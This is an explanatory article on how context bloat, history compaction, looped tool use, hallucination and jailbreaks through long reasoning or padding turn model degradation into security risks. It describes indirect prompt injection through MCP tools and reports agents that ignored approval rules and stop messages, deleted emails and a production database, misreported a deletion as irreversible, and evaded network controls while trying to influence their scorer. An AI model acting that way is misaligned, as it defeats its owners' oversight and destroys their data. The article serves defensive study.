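# Performance degradation in language models as a security risk: context bloat, hallucination, looped tool use and chain-of-thought hijacking

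## When does worse performance become a security problem?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once, which is hundreds of thousands in many current models.

Language models become less reliable as their input grows, a decline known as context rot. They sometimes present invented things as real, which is called hallucination. They can keep working when there is nothing left to do, and a long stretch of harmless reasoning can make them less likely to refuse a harmful request. In a chat window, these faults mostly waste the reader's time. They are more serious in an agent, a model that runs in a loop and acts through other software, because a poor output can delete a file, install a program or run up a bill.

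### One task from request to stop

Suppose the owner of a small web shop tells a coding agent to replace an outdated date-handling library, run the tests, and ask before changing anything in the live database. The request goes first to the host, the ordinary program around the model. The host combines the request with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, and sends all of it to the model as one input.

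The model only produces text. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which here might list where the old library is likely to appear. It then writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the host to run a function, such as a search through the project's files. The host runs the search, adds the result (the tool return) to the session record, and sends the longer record back to the model as the next input.

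The model keeps no memory between these inputs, so the twentieth input must contain everything that still applies, including the owner's instruction about the database. If the first input holds 5,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, the twentieth holds 43,000, and the instruction is one sentence among them. Many hosts shorten the record by compaction, which replaces its older parts with a summary, and the summary can omit the instruction.

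The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call, or when the session reaches a limit on rounds, time or money. If the developer set no limit, stopping depends entirely on the model's output.

Many of the tools agents use come from strangers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a host application connects to one or more servers, each of which offers tools. A tool has a name, a plain-language description, a parameter specification, internal code and a return value. By August 2025 the public could download or connect to more than 16,000 servers, most of them written by community developers, with no standard review. The descriptions and return values both enter the model's input, so whoever wrote the server for the shop's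 bug tracker also wrote part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. If that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the owner had given it. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it can also come through a web page or an email.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for ransomware. The training makes refusal likely, but it does not give the host a rule to check. The same process produces both correct answers and hallucinations. When the shop's agent needs a replacement library, the model may produce the name of a real one or a plausible name that no published library has, and nothing in the output shows which it is.

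### A test for security relevance

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can access it. Integrity means that data and actions stay as their owner authorised them. Availability means that a service works when its users need it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of AI security on these properties and adds accountability, since people remain answerable for what an agent does with their permissions.

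A loss of performance is a security matter, then, when someone can cause or predict it and it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

If the shop's agent takes four minutes instead of one because the provider's machines are busy, the owner only has to wait. But if it alters live customer records at round twenty without asking, it has made a change the owner had not authorised, which is a loss of integrity. The lapse in performance is tiny, since one sentence out of 43,000 tokens failed to influence one output, but that sentence was the only control on the database.

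A slow answer can meet the test too, if an outsider can cause it repeatedly with little effort. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, includes cases where an adversary can make a product consume excessive resources without doing equivalent work. Before language models existed, web clients could tie up servers this way by sending messages that took little work to produce but required the server to do computationally heavy decryption.

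An attacker who can predict a model's mistakes can exploit them without causing them. In slopsquatting, for example, an attacker registers a package name that a model tends to invent, then waits for somebody's agent to install the package.

Some harms fit the three properties less neatly. Denial of wallet, an attack that cheaply triggers computation the victim must pay for, may leave the service running well until the budget or quota runs out. Chang and colleagues still classify cost inflation as an availability problem, which is reasonable for a service that runs only as long as someone can pay for it. A model that writes malware on request mainly harms people outside the system. Within the system, this is an integrity failure because the model violates the operator's policy on what it may produce. Chang and colleagues treat the harmful content as a matter of AI safety and the technique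 that elicits it as a matter of security, and point out that attackers routinely use such techniques to obtain such content.

Some agent incidents do not involve degraded performance. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, circumvented network controls and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent reviewers found that many of the agents recognised the activity as out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the program that scored them. These agents were pursuing the wrong goal effectively, which is a different problem from an agent losing a rule when its context is summarised.

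### Who brings the failure about

A malicious user can attack a model directly by submitting requests. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes how such a user can flood an application with inputs of varying length, repeatedly send inputs longer than the context window, or submit queries that take unusually heavy processing. These attacks harm whoever runs the application. A user may also attack the model's refusal training to get output it would otherwise refuse to give.

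A malicious third party can attack an agent without having an account with the application or sending it any requests, by supplying text or a tool that the agent takes in while working for an innocent user. In Zhao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker publishes an MCP server under an appealing name, a user installs it in good faith, and the host and the model are free of malicious code. They derive twelve categories of attack, and the one concerning tool outputs includes diverting the agent's sequence of actions, denial of service and disinformation. They built demonstration servers for every category and found the attacks effective across a range of hosts and models. These results show that the attacks are feasible, but they don't measure how often attackers use them in practice.

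Carelessness causes the same failures without an attacker. A user pastes in an entire log file, or a developer connects forty tools whose descriptions take up much of the context window before work starts, and nobody limits the rounds of tool use. One email agent deleted messages from its owner's inbox after compaction had removed an instruction to wait for approval. According to Cisco, a coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing, and then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed.

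A malicious user or an outsider can exploit the same weakness that an accident can trigger, because the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens. Markers can show which part came from the developer, the user or a tool, and training gives those markers some weight, but they do not restrict the model the way access rules restrict a database. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, identifies this missing separation between data and instructions as the weakness attackers exploit to redirect an agent's goals. Ten thousand irrelevant tokens burden the model equally whether an attacker planted them or the owner pasted them in by mistake, and a host with no spending limit is exposed to the extra cost in either case.

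The cause still matters for defence. Cisco separates "the agent drifted on its own" from "something pushed it" because each calls for different controls. A filter on tool returns may catch a hidden instruction but will do nothing about an owner's oversized log file. Having the host block every change to the live database until the owner confirms it works whatever the cause, but only if the owner reads what is up for confirmation. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which draws on twelve months of attack tests against deployed agents, ranks bypassing human approval as the failure that testers exploited most consistently. They did so partly by wearing reviewers down with requests and partly by chaining small steps, none of which clearly called for review.

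Four failures meet the test. They differ in what gets worse and in who can make it worse.

| Failure | What is degraded | Who can trigger it | Typical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context rot through context bloat (an input full of material the task does not need) | Use of instructions and facts already in the input | A user, a third party whose text or tool the agent reads, or a careless owner or developer | The agent breaks an approval rule or acts on the wrong information |
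| Looped tool use, and reasoning without end | The decision to stop | A user, a third party, or a developer who set no limit | A large bill, or a slow or lost service |
| Chain-of-thought hijacking | Refusal of harmful requests | Chiefly a malicious user | Harmful instructions or malicious code |
| Hallucination | The truth of names, addresses and facts | Arises without an attacker, who need only predict it | Installation of an attacker's software, or an action based on a falsehood |

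### How the official classifications file these failures

Security classifications group risks by the attacker's method or by the resulting harm, and rarely by the decline in performance that connects them, so the same failure can appear in several categories.

Excessive consumption fits most clearly into an existing security category. OWASP ranked Unbounded Consumption tenth in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry covered any application that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", meaning runs of the model. It included denial of wallet and oversized inputs, but also the theft of a model by copying its answers in bulk, which involves no degradation. The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3, moved the entry to sixth. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, quotes the new text as warning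 of "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost" to the attacker, and lists reasoning models and chains of MCP tools among the things that multiply the expense. This warning is close to MITRE's older criterion of unequal work.

Cisco's first framework, from December 2025, includes both compute exhaustion and inflated costs under Availability Abuse. The OWASP guide to agents has a separate category called Resource Overload because agents can start further tasks and processes without being asked. In the "reflection loop trap", an attacker triggers endless self-analysis. The guide lists this under goal manipulation, although the effect is resource exhaustion.

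Hallucination falls under Misinformation in the OWASP list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that this entry rose from ninth place to seventh in 2026. Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking's weight, and the rest came from a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident data, the widest gap in the list. Prompt injection ranked first in the votes but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but public incident counts alone can't confirm it, because they would also be low if voters had overrated the risk.

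For agents, OWASP adds "cascading hallucination", in which a false statement enters an agent's memory or passes to other agents, and later steps build on it. Chang and colleagues list hallucination as a kind of harmful content, alongside unauthorised medical advice, and put the squatting of package and tool names under Supply Chain Compromise. Slopsquatting falls under both categories, because an attacker registers a package name that a model hallucinated.

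Context failures are the most scattered across categories. The OWASP guide lists "context window exploitation" under memory poisoning. In its scenario, an attacker spreads requests over several sessions so that the agent's limited memory never holds enough of them to reveal an attempt to gain higher privileges. Chang and colleagues use the same phrase under Communication Compromise. The second version of Microsoft's taxonomy, published in June 2026, adds seven categories to the April 2025 original. One is session context contamination, in which an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any single step. This definition depends on what the planted data contains, whereas context rot can result from volume alone. One control Microsoft recommends, limiting how much external content can influence a session, would help with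 both. None of the seven new categories covers runaway cost or hallucination.

Cisco's second version, published nine months after the first, comes closest to having a category for the forgotten rule. Its new heading, Agentic Autonomy Failures, includes goal drift, in which an agent's constraints and stop conditions erode over a long session. A case counts as goal drift only if no outside instruction introduced the new direction; otherwise it counts as goal hijacking. This division fits poorly when an attacker sends only large volumes of text. Because the text contains no instruction, the case would be classed as drift even though an attacker caused it.

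Cisco and the OWASP guide put the same well-known incident, an agent's deletion of a production database, in different categories. Cisco files it under Excessive Agency because the agent exceeded its authority with no attacker involved. The OWASP guide files it under supply chain attacks, and adds that the agent belonged to Replit, a coding platform, and had hallucinated a fake database.

Chain-of-thought hijacking has no separate entry in the OWASP lists, Cisco's framework or Microsoft's seven additions. It is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its training should make it refuse. The first version of Cisco's framework gave jailbreaks their own heading and put "reasoning corruption" under sabotage. The second merges jailbreaks with prompt injection because researchers are likely to disagree about which of the two categories the hardest attacks belong in. OWASP's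 definition of prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine gives it, covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so it includes this attack too. A team that logs the attack as a jailbreak or a prompt injection will record a hostile input, but not that the damage came through the length of the model's own reasoning.

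## Why do models get worse as their context fills up?

By the twentieth round, the input to the shop's agent is 43,000 tokens long. The owner wrote only a few dozen of those tokens, and the rest came from the developer, the tools and the model's earlier output.

### What fills a context

Tool descriptions take up context before any work starts. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave a debugging agent 20 cloud-management tools in addition to the three it used. The extra descriptions averaged 482 tokens each. At the fifth turn, the input averaged 12,623 tokens with the extra tools and 2,639 without them.

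Tool returns also fill the context, including web pages, file contents, test logs and error messages. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agents' search tool returned ten results per query, and a hard question can take hundreds of tool calls. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes agents that move a robot arm over hundreds of steps, and every observation adds an image to the context.

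Failed attempts stay in the record too, along with the model's comments on them. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the record grows when the host removes nothing, using Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The input peaked at 32,000 tokens in the median task and at 200,000, the model's limit, in the longest.

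An attacker can also lengthen the input on purpose. In Gamage's threat model, the attacker registers extra tools through ordinary MCP channels. Any host that loads every tool description then includes the attacker's text in each input. The attack works without malicious instructions in that text, so a filter that looks for them finds nothing.

### How attention spreads over more tokens

Language models use a calculation called attention to relate tokens to one another. Before producing the next token, the model scores every earlier token by its relevance to the current step. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model blends the information held at each token in proportion to its weight. Because this total is fixed, adding a token reduces the weights of the others.

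In an idealised case, one token matters and its score lies d above the scores of n other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is then

weight = e^d / (e^d + n)

With d = 8, e^d is about 2,981. Among 1,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 2,981 / 3,981, or about 0.75 of the total weight. Among 100,000, it gets 2,981 / 102,981, or about 0.03, even though its score is the same. If the shop owner's database rule were a single token of this kind, its weight would fall from 0.37 in the first input, which has 5,000 tokens, to 0.06 in the twentieth.

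To keep the weight at 0.75, e^d must equal 3n, so d must be about 8.0 for 1,000 tokens and 12.6 for 100,000. The model has to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply as the input grows, but a hundredfold increase in length raises the required d by only 4.6. Training on long inputs can provide some of that increase.

Real models have other advantages over the formula. Irrelevant tokens don't all score equally, and those that score very low take almost no weight however many there are. Each of a model's dozens of layers also runs many attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Every head has its own scores, so one can give a high weight to a token that gets little from the others, and later layers can build on its output. Even a weight of 0.03 may be enough if the contributions of the unrelated tokens largely cancel out. A reasoning model can also copy an early instruction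 into its chain of thought, so that it appears again close to where the model uses it.

Some models avoid part of the problem by design. Belcak and colleagues describe Gemma 4 31B, which alternates layers that cover only the nearest 1,024 tokens with layers that cover the whole input. The local layers attend to a fixed number of tokens, so a longer input doesn't dilute their attention. But they can't directly access a rule from the start of the session, so the model relies on the global layers for that.

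### Near-matches, position and unfamiliar lengths

Text that resembles the right answer does far more damage than ordinary text. In the idealised case, if the right token scores 8, a wrong token that scores 7 takes as much weight as e^7, or about 1,100, ordinary tokens. Adding ten such near-matches to 1,000 ordinary tokens cuts the right token's weight from 0.75 to 0.20. An agent's history contains many near-matches, such as old versions of a file, abandoned plans and errors from similar tests.

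Position may also matter, because attention scores depend partly on how far apart two tokens are. Xia and colleagues cite earlier research in which models overlooked information in the middle of long inputs. Newer tests have given conflicting results on how general this is.

Training may also be a cause. Most training text is short, so few examples require a model to connect a question to a passage 100,000 tokens earlier. A developer can extend the context window to a million tokens without making the model equally reliable across all of it.

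These explanations make different predictions. If attention spreads too thin, any filler should reduce accuracy. If near-matches cause the errors, unrelated filler should do little harm. If the cause is unfamiliar distance, accuracy should fall even when the filler gets no attention.

### The experiments of 2025

By mid-2025, most leading models scored almost perfectly on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model answers a question about one sentence hidden in a long document. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports results from harder versions of the test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that short, well-chosen inputs work better. But it published its code, and the design is simple enough for others to check.

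Chroma's researchers hid a sentence in texts of different lengths and asked models a question it answered, such as what was the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. They also added sentences that nearly answered the question, like one about advice from a college professor. Adding one of these lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Accuracy also fell faster as inputs grew when the question had less in common with the hidden sentence. The better models could answer the same questions in short inputs, so the questions weren't too hard for them.

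Two of Chroma's results fit the usual explanations poorly. All 18 models did better on average when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, though one might expect a hidden sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Accuracy also barely varied across the 11 positions tested for the hidden sentence. Position did matter in a separate task, where models copied a long run of identical words with one different word in it. They placed the different word most accurately when it came near the start.

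Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while the parts needed to answer a question averaged about 300. Every model did better when given only the relevant parts. Given a full history, Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question by incorrectly stating that the chat didn't contain the necessary dates. In the near-match tests, Claude models tended to decline when the answer was unclear, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A confident wrong answer is more dangerous in an agent because the agent can act on it.

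Chroma didn't explain the decline. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's ability to find information from its ability to use it. They put a problem at the start of the input, filler in the middle and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem and question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly from 30,000-token inputs, yet its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

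The researchers then replaced the filler with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

In their strictest test, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could give it no attention. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens, so thinly spread attention can't explain the drop. The remaining difference is the distance between the list and the question, which suggests that the model struggled with lengths that were rare in training. In another test, they put the spaces before the problem, which left the distance between problem and question unchanged. Accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B. The spaces could still absorb attention in this test,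 so more than one mechanism is probably involved.

These results are for two small models from 2024. Du and colleagues didn't check recitation in the larger commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs. Their performance also dropped less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the addition task. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6.

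Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy. The model recites the relevant part of the long input, then solves the problem in a new, short input. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It only works if the model can find the relevant part.

### Long searches and current models

Inserted essays are a poor imitation of the history an agent builds up through its own actions. Xia and colleagues ran four open models on three sets of difficult search questions and classified how each run ended. As the runs got longer, accuracy fell sharply and two endings became dominant. Either the agent reported that it couldn't find the answer, or it gave a wrong answer despite expressing unresolved doubts in its reasoning. This happened long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's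 runs ended in one of these two ways.

Hard questions take longer, so they could produce this pattern without context rot. But failed runs often ended the same way even on questions the model usually answered correctly. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed steps were also more likely to end this way. Both comparisons suggest that the accumulated failures themselves do harm.

Prompting GLM-4.7 to keep searching barely changed the rate, which went from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the history helped much more. When the host summarised the history of another model, Qwen3.5, each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the rate fell from 53.4% to 2.4% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. However, Qwen3.5 then made an average of 57.7 tool calls per question instead of 21.7, and 38% of runs hit a limit before giving any answer. Xia and colleagues left out closed models because these usually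 hide their reasoning, and they caution that other kinds of long task may fail differently.

Belcak and colleagues tested two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, in November 2026. On six sets of long tasks, they capped the input at 8,000 to 48,000 tokens by having the model summarise its progress. Accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points compared with keeping the full history. On long documents, they let the model use command-line tools to read selected passages instead of the whole text, and accuracy changed by −0.4 to +40 points.

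The researchers conclude that these tasks don't need long contexts. It is less clear from the results how much harm long contexts do. In the bug-fixing tasks, the median full history peaked at only 18,000 tokens for GPT 5.6 Sol and 32,000 for Opus 4.5, so most runs never became very long. The gains on long documents are larger, but the model also received tools for those tasks, which may explain some of the improvement.

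Retrieval from very long inputs improved quickly during 2026. A common test fills a long conversation with similar requests and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reports that in early 2026, on the version with eight similar requests at one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9%. CodingFleet, a site that compares coding models, reports that Gemini scored 84.9% on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, so length accounts for most of its failure at one million. In September, the software developer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-request test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at 512,000 to one million.

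Models still do worse with longer inputs on tasks that require more than retrieval. In GraphWalks, a model has to trace connections through a large network written out as text. Agentpedia, a site about AI agents, cites results from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Part of this drop may come from the task itself, because a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network to search, as Chroma points out. Anthropic claims more broadly that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks.

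Retrieval tests also give the model a cue that an agent often lacks, because the question identifies what to look for. When the shop's agent is about to change a database table at round twenty, nothing in the latest tool return prompts it to look for what the owner said about the database. A model with a near-perfect retrieval score may therefore still fail to apply the rule at the right moment.

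### Rules that weaken while still in view

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5.4. At turn 9, a user told the model never to recommend a product priced above $50. At turn 17, the model recommended a pair of headphones for $349, although the rule was still in the conversation. In five of the seven models tested, a numerical limit inside a rule stopped having an effect many turns later.

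Gamage measured the effect over 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each trial was a scripted debugging session in which the agent read a policy file with eight rules at turn 2. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and the other five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

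The clearest decline came from Mistral Large 3 without any extra tools. It followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. The longest sessions reached about 35,000 tokens, well within the model's context window. Gamage argues that this pattern is dangerous because an operator watching for required outputs, such as log entries, may see nothing wrong while the model is breaking prohibitions.

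One reason may be that each time the model produces a required phrase, the phrase stays in the context, where later responses can imitate it. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such example to imitate, and once the model breaks the prohibition, the context contains an example of the forbidden behaviour.

The title of Gamage's paper is broader than the data. In the same trials, Mistral followed the ban on first-person words almost perfectly, and its compliance with the ban on the word "however" stayed at 90% or more. Qwen 3.5 broke the rule requiring a fixed closing tag in more than half of trials at every depth. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so a growing context can't explain its failures. All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage notes that nobody has yet tested whether compliance with a rule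 such as "never reveal API keys" declines at the same rate.

Extra tools increased failures in many cases, but length wasn't the main reason in the two models where Gamage tested this. Descriptions of cloud-management tools caused more violations than descriptions of simple monitoring probes, even though the probe descriptions were slightly longer. The content of the descriptions accounted for 62% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of them in Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage attributes the fading to diluted attention, but distraction by related material fits this result at least as well.

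The robot-arm system in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* enforces its safety rule with separate tools instead of relying on the prompt. The tools store the obstacle's position outside the model's context and check each route before the arm moves, so the rule works the same way at step 300 as at step 3. Keeping a rule outside the context also protects it from deletion when the host summarises the history.

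### Padding and refusal

Refusal training can also become less effective in long contexts. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2024, fills the context with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The more examples the attacker includes, the more likely the model is to comply with the real request at the end. Later work suggests that length itself contributes, since even harmless or meaningless repetition can have an effect (reviewed in Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, 2026).

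In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (December 2025) tested how padding the context affects agents running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools. To measure the effect of length rather than planning ability, they chose the easiest version, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first.

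The main experiments placed up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia text related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano performed best with fiction, then related text, then random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. This order only partly fits the near-match explanation, because related text did less harm than random tokens.

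Padding after the task hurt more than padding before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to look back past the padding to find its instructions. The shop's agent is normally in this position, since the owner's request comes first and everything else is added after it.

GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, whose developers advertise context windows of one and two million tokens, lost more than half their performance on both harmless and harmful tasks by 100,000 tokens. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 declined much less, losing about 10 points on harmless tasks. GPT-5 refused most harmful requests at every length tested, so there was little performance on those tasks to measure.

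Refusal rates moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell sharply as the padding grew, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens, while the main text describes it as half the original, which would be about 40%.

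Over the range where GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose, its success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. The model was getting worse in general, so the extra refusals don't show that it became safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of them. A model that can no longer work out the task may also produce a message that it can't help, which the scoring counts as a refusal. With 800,000 tokens of padding, the refusal rate fell again while performance kept getting worse.

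The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that searches a private mailbox and then refuses to forward what it found has already done part of the harm. Some agents refused only after making tool calls, and this became relatively more common as the padding grew, especially in Grok 4 Fast.

A fall in refusals helps an attacker only if the model can still complete tasks. Grok refused less at 200,000 tokens, but by then it could complete hardly any. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a mild example of the more worrying case, in which a model refuses less and still works. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its refusals fell slightly and its scores on harmful tasks rose.

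Random tokens don't look much like a real agent's logs. The team also accessed three of the four models through an intermediary service, whose own safety filters may have affected the refusal rates.

### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

Fu and colleagues split the information behind each harmful request across several passages, none of which stated the whole aim. They ended the input with a neutral question, which the model could answer only by working out the aim. For comparison, they also stated the same requests plainly in the input. They tested 15 models on 100 requests, each surrounded by up to 64,000 tokens of text from books.

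An automated judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request, so the safe responses include partial answers as well as refusals. When the request was in plain words, 100% of responses were safe with no added text and 95% with 64,000 tokens. When the model had to infer the aim, an average of 55% were safe with no added text, 43% with 16,000 tokens and 42% with 64,000. Most of the gap between the two kinds of request therefore exists with no added text. Longer inputs widen it, but nearly all of the drop for inferred aims occurs by 16,000 tokens.

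Failure to find the passages doesn't explain the gap. When Fu and colleagues scattered harmless aims in the same way, GPT-oss-20b pieced them together almost without error at 64,000 tokens. On the most demanding harmful version, only 40% of its responses were safe. The position of the passages also made little difference. A company that screens documents one at a time will struggle to catch such an attack, because no single document contains the full request.

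More reasoning helped, unlike in attacks where long harmless reasoning weakens a refusal. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b responded safely 12% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 63% at the highest. From the reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b, Fu and colleagues found that in most failures at the lowest setting, the model pieced together the aim but didn't recognise it as harmful.

In the one small model tested, extra safety training with a method called SafePATH raised the share of safe responses to inferred aims from 34% to 82%. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 1.6% to 41.2%.

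## What happens to safety rules when an agent's history is summarised?

A model can fail to apply a rule that is still in its input. Compaction can also remove the rule from the input, and the agent then continues the same task without it.

### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the session record reaches a size the host's developer has chosen. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window. Some hosts start earlier to limit context rot and cost. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers to handle email and other chores, starts at 75% of the window or sooner, according to its documentation page *Compaction*.

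*Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent pauses, a model summarises the history, the summary replaces it, and the agent resumes. The agent's own model normally writes the summary, though a developer can use a cheaper one. Many hosts leave the system message (the developer's standing instructions) unchanged, and some also keep the latest messages word for word.

The summariser may not see the whole history. OpenClaw gives it at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. When the history to be summarised is longer than that, half of the allowance goes to its newest messages, a quarter to the user's earlier messages and a tenth to the oldest messages, with samples of the rest. If the summary takes too long, the host can drop old messages without writing a new summary. The full transcript stays on disk, but an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason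 to search the transcript for it.

Suppose the shop's host compacts at 40,000 tokens, which the agent reaches in round 19. A good summary of the work might record that the agent has replaced the library in 14 files, that two tests still fail because a database column stores dates in the old format, and that the next step is to convert the column. These details are accurate and useful, but the summary leaves out the owner's instruction to ask before changing the live database, and the agent's next step is to change it.

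Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary favours what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the safety rules. Their summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped many of them. A dropped rule is also harder to recover than details of the work, because the agent can reread its files to see what it has built, while a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation.

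Real coding sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions between people and coding agents, extracted 269 instructions that users had given before the agent's history was summarised, and had a language model check which ones the next summary contained. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions overall. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

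### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent deleted messages anyway. In posts on X that Willison reproduces, Yue wrote that the routine had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction," she wrote, "it lost my original instruction". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) report that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says it deleted the entire inbox.

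The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue herself, who didn't consider the matter settled. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she told another user that she might have missed something. A leftover instruction would have pushed the agent in the same direction as the loss of the rule.

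Yue's attempts to stop the agent also failed. A screenshot shows four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the first asking what the agent was doing and the last reading "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing delete commands until she ran to the Mac mini running it and killed its processes. In a version dated the day after her post, OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that stop a run. Before then, the host probably treated those messages as ordinary conversation, so this was a separate fault from the lost instruction.

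Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar case 100 times in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and could list, read and delete emails. The user asked the agent for suggestions and told it not to act until instructed. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the host compacted it, and the user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

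The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%). This suggests that Yue's explanation is plausible, though it can't establish what happened on her computer.

### Nine rules and seven models

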